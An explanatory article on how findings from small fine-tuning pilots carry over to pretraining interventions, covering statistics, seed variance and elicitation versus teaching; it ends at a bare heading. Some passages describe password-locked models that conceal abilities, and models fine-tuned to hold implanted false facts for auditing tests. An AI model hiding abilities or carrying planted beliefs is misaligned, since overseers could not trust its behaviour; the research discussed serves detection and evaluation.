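# From a small fine-tuning pilot to full pretraining: what carries over and what fails only at scale

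## What changes between a fine-tuning pilot and a pretraining run

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a text and computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. Its behaviour depends heavily on the text it is trained on, so a developer who wants different behaviour can add, remove, rewrite or annotate training documents. Such a change to the training text is an intervention. Applying one to the full corpus of a large model is slow and expensive. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) puts a single training run of its 32-billion-parameter model, with the recipe already settled, at about 56 days on 1,024 GPUs, or $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour.

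Researchers usually begin with a pilot. They take an already trained model, train it a little further on a few hundred or a few thousand examples, and check whether its behaviour changes. If it does, the obvious next step is to make the same change to the whole pretraining corpus and train a new model from scratch.

The pilot and the full run share an objective and nearly all of their mathematics, but at least five things besides the budget change between them, and any of these can change the result.

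### Loss, gradient steps and learning rate

Take the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", an example from *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025). During training the network receives "The quick brown fox" and outputs a probability for each token in its vocabulary. The next-token loss at that position is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to "jumps". If that probability was 1, the loss is 0; if it was 0.5, the loss is 0.69; if it was 0.01, the loss is 4.6. The same calculation follows for "over", and so on to the end. Xiao and Zhu (2025), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, write the training objective as the sum of these losses over every position of every text:

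Loss(θ) = − Σ log Pr_θ(next token | all tokens before it)

Here θ stands for the network's weights, its billions of adjustable numbers. Before training, the weights are random and the network assigns almost equal probability to every token, so with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens the loss per token starts near log 32,000, about 10.4.

Training lowers the loss by gradient descent. The gradient is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises as that weight rises. A gradient step moves every weight a little in the opposite direction:

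new θ = θ − η × gradient

The learning rate, η, sets the size of the step. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) describes the process as a descent towards a low point in a landscape. Developers mostly use refined versions of this rule, such as AdamW, but the refinements don't matter yet.

A document's effect on the weights depends on what else is in the batch, because the training program averages the gradient over the whole batch. The program also computes the gradient at the current weights, so the same document can change a trained network and an untrained one in quite different ways.

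### From random weights to an assistant

Pretraining starts from random weights and trains the model to predict the next token on a very large corpus. The resulting base model continues text fluently but has not been specifically trained as an assistant. Midtraining, which comes next, has no standard definition, but *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses the term for an intermediate phase that mixes general text with more specialised data, such as code, mathematics and instructions. This phase is shorter than pretraining and typically longer than fine-tuning.

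Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. It usually includes supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, preference training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) represents the sequence as M_post[M_mid[M_pre[M_rand]]], read from the inside out, with each stage starting from the previous stage's weights. Before post-training, Olmo 3 goes through up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, 100 billion of midtraining and another 50 or 100 billion to extend the length of text the model can handle.

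Fine-tuning continues training an existing model on a much smaller dataset. Xiao and Zhu use essentially the same formula for it as for pretraining, but start from the pretrained weights. For examples that pair an instruction with a response, they compute the loss only on the response. A pilot that trains on plain documents can compute it on every token.

Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights, which takes a lot of memory. *LoRA* (Hu et al., 2021) introduced the common alternative, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which uses less memory by freezing the original weights and training only a small added set. It replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, where B is tall and thin and A is short and wide. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and B and A share an inner dimension (the "rank") of 64, they have 524,288 entries together, or 3.1% of the 16.8 million in W. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) notes that developers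 can merge BA into W after training, so the adapted model runs no slower than the original.

Full fine-tuning and LoRA need different learning rates. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) arrive at about 0.00003 for full fine-tuning and 0.001 for LoRA, with LoRA training 3% to 13% of the parameters. A LoRA pilot also differs from pretraining in that it restricts the form that changes to the weights can take.

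### An invented pilot and its arithmetic

Here is a pilot to reason with. It is invented, and nobody has run it. A team collects 300 documents, each of which describes somebody's conduct: a landlord keeps a deposit without cause, a nurse reports her own mistake. To each document the team adds a short comment on that conduct, which brings the length to 500 tokens. It fine-tunes a 7-billion-parameter base model on the 300 documents and then asks the model about new situations. Suppose that the answers now pay noticeably more attention to who gets hurt. The team proposes to add such comments throughout a pretraining corpus. (The idea has a real counterpart in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), where a language model writes short reflections on pretraining texts.)

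One pass through the pilot data is 300 × 500 = 150,000 tokens. In a research run, *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 500 billion tokens of pretraining and 50 billion of midtraining. In a large open run, *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) pretrained a 7-billion-parameter model on 22 trillion tokens.

| | Invented pilot | Research run (Tice and colleagues) | Large open run (K2-Horizon, 7B) |
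|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 150,000 per pass | 550 billion | 22 trillion |
| Multiple of the pilot | 1 | about 4 million | about 150 million |
| Starting weights | trained | random | random |
| Commented documents | 300, all of the data | 11 million, if they fill 1% | 440 million, if they fill 1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning afterwards | none | about 4 billion tokens | 250 billion tokens |

K2-Horizon's 7B run processed about 19.9 million tokens in each gradient step, and the pilot's entire dataset is less than 1% of that. The run took 1.1 million steps, while the pilot, with 16 documents per batch, gets through its data in 19 steps.

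Each run by Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 hours of computing time on H100 processors, which are widely used for AI training. At that rate, one H100 would process the pilot's 150,000 tokens in roughly twenty seconds.

### Five changes at once

The team can read all 300 of the pilot's documents in about a working day. But 1% of the research corpus is 11 million documents, and people will read only a tiny fraction of them, so software has to pick the documents and a language model has to write the comments. The larger set adds variety that the pilot lacked, which may well help. It also brings in all the selection rule's oddities and the comment-writing model's recurring faults, some of which 300 documents would not reveal.

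The share of the training mix changes too. In the pilot, commented documents make up 100% of the data, a set-up known as narrow fine-tuning. In the full corpus they might make up 1%. Write p for that share, and the average gradient at each step is

gradient = p × (gradient from commented documents) + (1 − p) × (gradient from everything else)

With p = 1 the second term vanishes, and nothing in the data holds the model to its old behaviour. With p = 0.01 the second term carries 99% of the weight. But the full run takes vastly more steps, so the comments exert their small pull far more often. Describing the dose of an intervention therefore takes two numbers, the count of documents and their share of all tokens. No full run can match the pilot on both. If the team uses its original 300 documents in a run of 550 billion tokens, their share falls to one token in about 3.7 million. If it keeps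 the share at 100%, it needs 1.1 billion commented documents. The team still has to find out whether the effect depends on the share or the count, because the pilot tested only one value of each.

The starting weights also differ. A 7B base model has already been trained on an enormous amount of text about landlords, deposits and blame, so the comments may only elicit a way of talking that it could already produce. A pretraining run starts from random weights, so there is no existing behaviour to elicit. Early in the run, a comment on the landlord can teach the network little beyond which tokens are common and which tend to follow one another. The team therefore needs to know whether its pilot elicited a behaviour or taught one. It also has to decide when the commented documents should appear, because the network near the end of the run is very different from the network at the start.

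The length and size of the run matter in their own right. K2-Horizon's 7B model trained at a peak learning rate of 0.0003, ten times the usual figure for full fine-tuning, and took 3,000 steps just to warm up to that peak. The pilot would end very early in that warm-up. A long run also allows time for slow processes to have visible effects and for hardware and numerical faults to occur. If the final model is larger than 7B, its size changes as well. Given these differences, it is unclear whether proxy runs, meaning small pretraining runs that stand in for the large one, can forecast its result, and which abilities or faults they would miss. A more practical worry is how to keep the run going to the end.

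Finally, the team measured the effect of the comments immediately after the pilot's last gradient step. A pretrained model still has to go through post-training, which in the runs by Tice and colleagues meant about 4 billion tokens of supervised fine-tuning, some 27,000 times the pilot's data, and then 270,000 preference pairs. Either stage can strengthen, overwrite or hide the effect, so the pilot doesn't show how much of it would survive. If the team had fine-tuned a finished assistant instead of a base model, the comments would have come after post-training in the pilot but before it in the full run.

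A full run makes all five changes at once, so if the results are disappointing, the team can't tell which change was responsible. Intermediate experiments can separate some of them. Mixing the 300 documents into ordinary text lowers their share of the training data without changing the starting weights. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) distinguishes training a whole model from scratch from *continual pretraining experiments*, which apply an intervention to a partly trained model and continue training from there. These experiments restore the surrounding corpus with a fraction of the compute, but they can't show how the comments would affect a model that starts from random weights.

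Teams have less evidence to draw on than they might expect. Sun and Dredze (2024) observed in *Amuro & Char* that researchers had largely studied the benefits of pretraining and fine-tuning separately. Some experiments now follow one intervention through every stage, but each run takes 20,000 GPU-hours, so few teams can do many of them.

### Three ways the inference fails

The most common failure is that the effect shrinks or reverses. A model trained on the commented corpus attends to who gets hurt hardly more than a model trained without comments, or even less. The intervention did reach the model, but its effect differed from the pilot's. The change is often gradual. If the effect weakens steadily as the commented corpus becomes a smaller share of the training data or as the model grows, runs at several shares and model sizes can show the decline, which a single pilot cannot, before anyone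 pays for the large run.

A large run can also produce behaviour that appeared in no smaller run. For example, the large model might learn to recognise the style of the comments and behave considerately only when text in that style is nearby. A smaller model that can't recognise the style wouldn't show this problem. Researchers call it emergence when performance stays at chance level up to some scale and then rises. Extrapolating from smaller runs is little help in predicting emergence, because the trend is flat up to that scale. The team has to think in advance about what might appear and test for it during the run, including behaviour unrelated to the purpose of the comments.

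The remaining possibility is that the run or the data pipeline breaks. The training loss may jump suddenly (a loss spike) and fail to recover, or a script may attach each comment to the wrong document. The idea behind the intervention could still be sound, because the experiment didn't test it. The team can guard against these failures by checking the data, monitoring the loss, and saving copies of the weights to return to. More pilots or a better theory of dilution won't help.

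These failures can be hard to tell apart by the final score alone. Suppose a bug silently drops the comment from half of the documents. The loss curve stays smooth, the run finishes on schedule, and the effect is weaker than the team hoped. Anyone who looks only at the final score will blame dilution, although the model was trained on only half of the intended comments.

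## Checking that the pilot effect is real

The invented team compared its fine-tuned model with the base model it started from and found that the fine-tuned model's answers focused more on who gets hurt. The comments may not be the reason, since training on the 300 stories about landlords and nurses without comments might have the same effect. The difference might also come from a lucky choice of test questions, a lucky order of training documents, or a test that resembles the training text. A pilot run takes minutes, so the team can check all of these possibilities before it commits to a pretraining run.

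### A matched control

As a control, the team needs to fine-tune a second copy of the base model on the same number of matched examples without the intervention. Deleting the comments would shorten the control's documents, so the two models would train on different amounts of text as well as different content. A closer match keeps the same 300 stories and gives each a comment of the same length about something else, such as the setting or the prose style. The learning rate, batch size and number of steps stay the same.

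The base model is a poor comparison because fine-tuning can change behaviour that the data don't address. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports a substantial rise in harmful answers after fine-tuning in every case tested, including fine-tuning on Dolly, a general-purpose set of instructions and responses. A team that measured only before and after fine-tuning would attribute that shift to its intervention rather than to fine-tuning itself.

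A control can also show that the supposed cause of an improvement contributes little or nothing. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned models to reason in Greek. They scored every training example for how well its reasoning was structured, kept the top 15,607, and predicted that training on these would beat training on a random selection by more than 2 points. The model trained on the top examples scored 69.5, and a control trained on 15,607 examples drawn at random from the same pool scored 69.0.

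Some pilots can add a version designed to produce the opposite effect. *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) describes fine-tuning the small model GPT-2 on text that amplified, weakened or reversed the evidence for a grammatical preference. The measured preference moved by +0.73, −0.43 and −0.29 respectively, and by +0.03 in the control. This pattern is hard to explain as a general effect of fine-tuning.

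### What 300 questions can establish

Suppose the team now puts 300 new questions to each model. The control answers 55% correctly and the commented model 62%. Those percentages would change with a different 300 questions, and the standard error measures by how much. For a score s on n independent questions it is √(s(1 − s)/n), which gives 2.9 points for the control and 2.8 for the commented model. If each model had its own set of questions, the standard error of the difference would be

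√(2.9² + 2.8²) ≈ 4.0 points

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from about −1 to +15. The comments might have done nothing or helped twice as much as the team thinks.

If both models answer the same questions, the team can do better, because a hard question tends to be hard for both of them and much of the luck cancels. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for this paired comparison:

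SE of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × correlation)

The correlation is between the two models' scores, question by question. Suppose the answers fall out like this:

| | Commented model right | Commented model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Control right | 138 | 27 |
| Control wrong | 48 | 87 |

The totals are still 55% and 62%. The correlation between the models' results is about 0.5, which lowers the standard error to 2.9 points and narrows the interval to about +1 to +13. With a correlation of zero, pairing would not narrow the interval.

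*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that on most tests the paired standard error is close to the standard error of one model alone. That gives 2.9 here as well. Part of the remaining error comes from the models' randomness, since a model can answer the same question differently each time, and averaging several answers per question reduces this part. For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang puts the smallest difference that typically reaches significance at 11 points unpaired, 8 paired, and 2 to 4 with both pairing and averaging.

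Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature, the setting that controls how varied the answers are, to get rid of the randomness. Lowering it changes the behaviour under study, and in one of his worked cases it triples the part of the variance that averaging can't remove.

All of these formulas assume that the questions are independent. If the team wrote 60 situations and phrased each in five ways, the resulting 300 questions provide much less evidence than 300 independent ones would. Miller found that accounting for groups of related questions made the standard error three times larger on one reading-comprehension test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) accounts for them by resampling whole questions, each with all its paraphrases, when estimating the error.

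### Several random seeds

With more questions, the team can measure these two models more precisely, but it wants to know the effect of the comments. Fine-tuning again on the same 300 documents with a different random seed would produce a somewhat different model. The seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator. It determines the order of the documents and, with LoRA, the starting values of some of the added weights.

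In the classic study, *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, to classify sentences. They did 2,100 runs across four datasets, changing only the random seeds. The scores had a standard deviation of 6.9 points on a dataset of about 2,500 examples and 0.3 points on one of 67,000. Data order and the starting values of the new final layer contributed about equally to the variation, although that layer held only 0.0006% of the weights. On the three smaller datasets, some runs failed, scoring about as well as always guessing the most common answer.

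When fine-tuning runs fail on small datasets, the cause may be too few training steps rather than too little data. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020), in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, tested this by cutting three datasets to 1,000 examples and training with 25 seeds on each. Three passes through the reduced data produced many more failed runs, but the failures almost disappeared when they trained for as many steps as on the full data. A recipe with 20 passes and smaller early updates cut the standard deviation on a grammar test from 25.6 to 1.8.

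The invented pilot's 19 steps are very few by this standard. The BERT figures don't carry over directly because the pilot has no new classification layer, but recent models show large seed effects too. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained a 36-billion-parameter model with LoRA three times on the same data, and the runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. That is a range of 7.7 points, and they had spent weeks interpreting smaller differences between datasets and recipes.

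The two kinds of error add up. Take a seed standard deviation of 3 points, an assumed figure somewhat below the 4.4 that Kirouane and Petrocheilos measured. Then

(total SE)² = (paired SE)² + 2 × (seed SD)² ÷ (seeds per model)

With one seed per model, the total standard error is √(2.9² + 18), or 5.1 points, and the interval around the 7-point gain widens to between −3 and +17. Ten times as many questions would reduce the standard error only to 4.3, because a training seed shifts the answers to many questions together. Using five seeds per model with the original 300 questions reduces it to 3.4.

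The number of seeds needed depends on the measure. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate that they would have needed about 11 seeds per condition to reliably detect a 6.3-point difference, and about 40 to detect a 3.2-point difference. Yet the typical length of the model's reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words across the same three runs. Safety scores can vary considerably with the seed. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, five fine-tunes of one small model that differed only in seed had harmfulness scores from 0.73 to 0.82. A handful of seeds also estimates the seed variance only roughly. The 4.4-point standard deviation from Kirouane and Petrocheilos's three runs had a 95% interval of 2.3 to 27.7 points.

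Wang found that among pairs of models that differed only in training seed, significant differences turned up more often than chance predicts on one benchmark and less often on another. The team can check whether its own test finds too many or too few by comparing two controls with different seeds as if one had received the intervention. If such comparisons regularly produce 7-point differences, the 7-point difference in the pilot is little evidence that the comments had an effect.

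The team may be able to spot seed noise with less compute by comparing checkpoints from a single run. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, pretrained 20 one-billion-parameter models, varying the initial weights in ten and the data order in the other ten. Benchmarks whose scores differed widely between seeds also tended to vary more between the last checkpoints of a single run. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the scores of 1-billion-parameter models varied over a range of 1.7 points across their final 30 checkpoints. The team could save several checkpoints near the end of its pilot and look for the same variation, but Heineman and colleagues established the link for pretraining, and a 19-step fine-tune may behave differently.

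### Several prompt formats

Repeating a run with new seeds doesn't correct for a test that favours one model. Kirouane and Petrocheilos saw a loss of 3.0 points in commonsense reasoning in all 12 of their fine-tuned models, but the models had not forgotten the skill. Fine-tuning had changed how they wrote their answers. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos put the same questions in a format that constrained the answer, the loss became a gain of 1.7 points.

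A bias like this can just as easily favour the intervention. Suppose many of the team's comments contain a sentence such as "The person harmed here is the tenant", and the test asks who is harmed in a new story. The commented model has been trained on 300 examples of this exercise and the control on none, so some or all of the 7 points could come from familiarity with the task.

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) shows how large such an advantage can be. The paper defines training on the test task as using knowledge of a test's tasks during training, which is different from leaking the answers. Among 56 base models compared at equal pretraining compute, those trained after November 2023 led older ones by 7 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and by 19 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Fine-tuning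 every model on the same task data shrank both leads to about half a point.

The test format alone could create a lead. On ARC Challenge, the newer models had no advantage when the researchers scored each possible answer by the probability the model assigned to it as a continuation of the question. When the researchers listed the options and had the model pick one, the newer models led by 12 points. The questions were the same in both formats, so memorised answers are an unlikely explanation.

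Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' remedy is to give every model the same practice before the test. The team could do this with questions on unrelated subjects, but it would have to use only a small amount. The paper used about 30 million tokens of multiple-choice practice, 200 times the pilot's entire dataset, and that much training might erase a real effect along with the false one. It is simpler to test in several formats, including some that look nothing like the comments. The team might ask both models to advise the tenant, or to continue a story in which the landlord has to decide. If the gain appears only when the prompt asks who is harmed, the team has probably taught the model an answer format.

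### Questions from outside the training set

Having a language model write the 300 test questions from the 300 training documents would spoil the comparison, even with a matched control, although it is the quickest way to produce them. Both models were trained on the text about the landlord, but only the model trained with comments also saw a judgment of him. That model could answer a question about him by recalling the comment, without having learned anything about harm in general.

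The test therefore needs situations that didn't appear in the pilot, preferably written by someone who hasn't read the training documents. If a language model writes the questions and expected answers, it helps to use a different one from the model that wrote the comments. Otherwise the questions and answers may repeat phrases that are common in the comments, which the commented model has just been trained on.

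### Why a selected effect is too large

Suppose the true gain is 3 points and the standard error is 4. A result is statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if it is at least 1.96 × 4 = 7.8 points from zero, so every significant gain from this pilot overstates the true gain by a factor of at least 2.6. An accurate result of 3 points would not be significant, and the team would probably drop the idea.

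*Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) calls this a Type M error, for magnitude, and defines the exaggeration ratio as the average size of the significant estimates divided by the true effect. With normally distributed errors, this pilot would reach significance about 12% of the time, and the significant results would have an average size of nearly 10 points, a ratio of about 3.3. Roughly one in 34 of them would have the wrong sign. If the true effect were 2.8 standard errors instead, 80% of pilots would reach significance and the ratio would be 1.12.

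Choosing the best of several runs has a similar effect, even without a significance test. Dodge and colleagues fine-tuned BERT 625 times on one dataset, changing only the random seed. Their best run scored 77.3, against about 70 in earlier publications that used the same model and method. The same selection happens when a team tries ten kinds of comment and takes the most promising one forward, or when a reader hears only about the pilots that worked.

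Gelman and Carlin advise planning with an effect size from outside the experiment, because small preliminary studies that look interesting are likely to overstate the effect. If a 3-point gain is realistic, the standard error has to fall to about 1.1 points. Miller calculates that a paired test needs about 969 questions to detect a 3-point difference 80% of the time, but the calculation leaves out seed variance. With the assumed seed standard deviation of 3 points, even ten seeds per model would leave the total standard error at 1.7 points. A less noisy measure may help more than adding seeds. For example, a team could measure the probability the model assigns to the right answer instead of scoring each answer as right or wrong. Heineman and colleagues found that continuous measures like this made benchmarks more reliable.

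Once the team has picked its version of the comments, it should rerun the pilot with new seeds and new questions, and use only the second estimate to plan pretraining. Otherwise it may expect a gain of 8 points because selection inflated the first estimate, see a gain of 3 after pretraining, and blame dilution, even though the true effect in the pilot was also 3.

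## Telling elicited behaviour from learned behaviour

Suppose the team reruns its pilot with new seeds and new questions, and the commented model still beats the control. The comments do change the model, but the team can't tell whether the comments taught it to notice who gets hurt or only elicited an ability it already had, because either would raise the score.

### Why 300 documents can be enough

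A base model might continue a story about a withheld deposit in the style of an advice column, with attention to the injured party, 5% of the time. Raising that to 50% means multiplying the odds by 19, which in principle takes only about 4.2 bits of information (log₂ 19). Teaching the same behaviour from nothing would mean supplying everything an advice column depends on, including what a deposit is, when a landlord has to return one and how people write about being wronged. Fine-tuning doesn't adjust a single probability in isolation, but the arithmetic shows why eliciting a behaviour the model already has can take so much less data than teaching it a new one.

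In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024) looked for this kind of selection inside small networks whose abilities they knew. In one experiment, they took a network that counted one letter in a string and fine-tuned it to count another. The two counts always differed by the same amount in the fine-tuning data, so the network could get every answer right by running its old count and adding a constant. In cases like this, they often found that fine-tuning had left the old ability intact and added a small step in the later layers, which they call a wrapper. Removing a few neurons or training for a few steps on the original data brought the old behaviour back. A wrapper that adds a constant gives wrong answers when the two counts differ by any other amount.

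These were toy tasks, but Jain and colleagues also found supporting evidence in language models trained on simple children's stories. If the invented pilot worked the same way, training on its comments only slightly modified abilities the model had learned elsewhere.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis and its critics

The best-known version of this idea is the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues proposed in *LIMA* (2023). It holds that a model gains almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment (here, training it to act as an assistant) only teaches it which style and format to use with people. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and responses, about 750,000 tokens. On 300 test prompts, human raters tended to prefer its answers to those of a similar model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples,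 and judged them equal to or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time. The model could hold a conversation although its fine-tuning set contained no dialogues, and adding just 30 of them greatly improved this ability.

LIMA makes it plausible that 300 documents could change how a model answers, but it attributes most of its result to pretraining, which the pilot doesn't change. Its evidence is also mostly preferences between answers, which depend a good deal on style.

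Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, replaced preferences with benchmarks that have right answers. They fine-tuned models from three families on up to 10,000 examples and found that performance P rose with the number of examples D as a power law:

P ∝ D^(1/b)

The constant b depends on the task and the model. If b were 4, doubling the score would take 16 times as many examples. The formula has no plateau, whether at 1,000 examples or any other number. However, when the researchers sorted the models' mistakes by type, they found that formatting had mostly stopped improving after 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling.

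They also fine-tuned one 8-billion-parameter model on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems. The LIMA version solved 14.7% of the problems in GSM8K, and the mathematics version solved 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers, it preferred the LIMA version's on 84.4% of the problems and the mathematics version's on 0.24%. A language model grading the invented team's answers for thoughtfulness could make the same mistake. At 300 documents, the pilot may already show the full change in tone but only the beginning of any change in judgment.

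Another approach is to measure how much of the change a shallow adjustment can reproduce. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) froze all of a base model except its last layer, which converts the network's internal state into token probabilities, and trained that layer to imitate the finished chat model. The adjusted model fully matched the chat model on the tests of safety and toxicity. Averaged over two model sizes, it recovered 78% of the gain in truthfulness and 58% of the gain in mathematics. This suggests that avoiding harmful answers can depend much more on restyling than mathematics does, so changes seen in a pilot about moral comments may also be shallow.

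Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, argue that the dispute persisted because nobody had defined "knowledge" or "superficial" precisely. They propose to measure how much information a model still needs before it can do a task:

C(T_δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T when it has access to the weights θ

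The program can contain a prompt, compressed training examples or a set of LoRA weights, so the definition lets us compare all three by length. The hypothesis is that pretraining makes the required program short for many difficult tasks. Nobody can compute the shortest length exactly, but the length of any program that works is an upper limit.

Some of those limits are very low. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model to 72.2% on GSM8K, when none of the unadapted base models in the study had exceeded 29.6%. Reaching 78.4% took a program the size of a small image file, and much larger programs did not improve the score substantially. Their answer to Raghavendra and colleagues is that reaching a fairly high score can take very little information, even if the last few points take a great deal.

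By this measure the hypothetical pilot is large. If the base model's loss on the documents averages 2 nats (about 2.9 bits) per token, the 150,000 tokens compress to about 430,000 bits, roughly 100 times the length of the program that took Olmo 3 to 72.2%. The pilot therefore supplied more than enough information to bring out a substantial ability the model already had, so a strong result isn't evidence that the pilot taught that ability.

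Vergara-Browne and colleagues also adapted networks with random weights, using almost the same method. Their best GSM8K score with a random 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 was 1.1%, compared with 67.6% for the pretrained model. During full pretraining, a model learns the abilities that the random network lacks from the whole corpus, but the pilot doesn't show what the comments would contribute.

The team can get a first hint from the pilot's own learning curve by fine-tuning on 50, 100, 200 and 300 documents. If the gain is complete at 50, elicitation or a change of format looks likely. A steady climb is harder to interpret. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that more data can improve the score in either case, and that an ability the model has but doesn't show can look exactly like a missing one before training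 starts. They propose measuring the information that training adds:

EDL = (sum of the losses on each example just before the model trains on it) − n × (the final model's average loss on new examples)

Suppose 300 comments have an average loss of 210 nats each when the model first trains on them, and new comments have an average loss of 200 nats after training. The excess description length (EDL) is 300 × (210 − 200) = 3,000 nats, or about 4,300 bits. Random labels would give an EDL near zero, because a model can't learn anything from them that helps with new examples. Donoway and colleagues show that elicitation and teaching differ in how EDL grows with the amount of data, and that learning a format produces a brief burst at the start. The pilot has only 19 steps, so much of it could fall within that burst.

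### Olmo 3 and the missing culprits

If examples teach a behaviour through their content, deleting the responsible examples should remove it. In 2026 a group of researchers tested this on Olmo 3. They trained a rank-64 LoRA on the midtrained 7-billion-parameter model, using about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning data. The fine-tuned model behaved like an assistant. More often than the midtrained model, it told upset users that their feelings were valid, presented both sides of an argument, put words in bold and refused requests.

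The researchers then scored every training example for its likely contribution to each habit. Their methods ranged from gradient-based estimates of influence to prompting another language model to rate the examples. They deleted the highest-scoring 10% or 25% of examples and trained again. For most habits, this worked no better than deleting the same number at random.

The scoring methods could find training examples that caused misaligned answers when there were any. In a separate mixture of 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 harmless ones, deleting the half that the language model picked out cut misaligned answers from 18.7% to zero. Random deletion cut them only to 13.9%.

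More surprisingly, training on only coding or only reasoning problems brought back many of the same habits, even though coding solutions have little to do with feelings. Refusal was the main exception. Deleting the highest-scoring examples reduced it, and adding such examples to the coding-only set brought it back.

The researchers' best guess is that most of the habits emerged together. Midtraining had already exposed the model to instructions and worked reasoning, so it may have learned to act as a fairly complete assistant, and almost any question-and-answer data was enough to bring that behaviour out. They supported this by cutting off assistant answers just before a habit appeared and having the midtrained model continue. It showed most of the habits itself, but refusing requests and validating feelings seemed to be new.

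The evidence isn't conclusive. The habits could also have been present faintly throughout the data, including the code, where no filter could isolate them. In another part of the study, stripping the bold type from bolded training documents did not reduce bold type in the answers, but in a reader's quick attempt to repeat the experiment, removing it from the right documents did reduce it.

The Olmo 3 result means that the invented team's examples may trigger an effect that their content did not teach. The matched control, which used comments on setting or prose style, shows that the moral comments had an effect the other comments didn't, but not that the model learned moral judgment from them. The moral comments may have cued the advice-column style, which includes attention to the injured party among many other features. A few dozen sermons might have worked just as well. The comments could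 still be valuable in pretraining, where they would help form whatever style the model later draws on, but the team didn't measure that effect.

### What narrow fine-tuning distorts

Even when the content of the examples matters, training a model only on them changes it in ways that training on a broad corpus would not. The essay *Narrow finetuning is different* describes three such distortions.

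When the fine-tuning data are narrow, the pilot's loss doesn't depend on how the model behaves on other tasks, such as writing a recipe or answering a chemistry question. Its behaviour on those tasks can therefore drift without raising the loss.

Salience is the tendency of the training topic to turn up where it doesn't belong. One of the essay's authors had fine-tuned models on invented documents to implant false facts, hoping to test auditing methods on them. The models brought up the facts in conversations only loosely related to them, which made the auditor's task too easy. Other researchers decoded the models' intermediate activations (the numbers passed from layer to layer) into words, and found traces of the implanted facts before anyone asked a relevant question. When the authors trained new models on a mixture of the invented documents and generic text, the models still believed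 the facts, but these seemed less prominent.

The authors also suspect that what a model learns from narrow data is fragile, meaning that it depends more on context and carries over less well to related tasks. There is less evidence for this. One researcher who replied to the essay had worked on password-locked models, which hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. He said he had compared training from scratch with fine-tuning on a toy task, and the fine-tuned version was more fragile. He therefore guessed that recovering a hidden ability takes 2 to 10 times as many examples as his published results suggested.

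Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, measured salience in 33 narrowly fine-tuned models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the differences between their activations over the first five tokens. For a model fine-tuned on false facts about baking, the average difference decoded to words such as "Culinary". When they added it back into the model during a request for a joke about a barista, the model wrote about cakes. An automated investigator given these differences identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. One that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with ten times as many questions.

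They attribute this to overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can lower its loss with a constant bias towards cakes. They tested this by replacing the cake-like part of the activations with its value in the original model. The loss on the fine-tuning documents rose in all three models they examined, which suggests the bias had been helping there, while the loss on ordinary text fell in two of them, where the bias had been hurting.

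Adding generic text to the fine-tuning data removed much of the bias. With 40,000 fine-tuning documents, adding 4,000 ordinary ones made a clear difference, and adding 80,000 brought the steered text close to normal. But in one of the three models, belief in the implanted facts also weakened markedly. The broad fine-tuning that produces chat models left little or no trace.

The invented pilot has far fewer documents, and Minder and colleagues found that smaller sets leave weaker traces. The team should still ask its model for recipes and train times. If the answers keep mentioning who might get hurt, some of the pilot's gain probably comes from a constant bias towards the subject, and that part could disappear once the comments make up only a small part of the corpus.

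### Emergent misalignment

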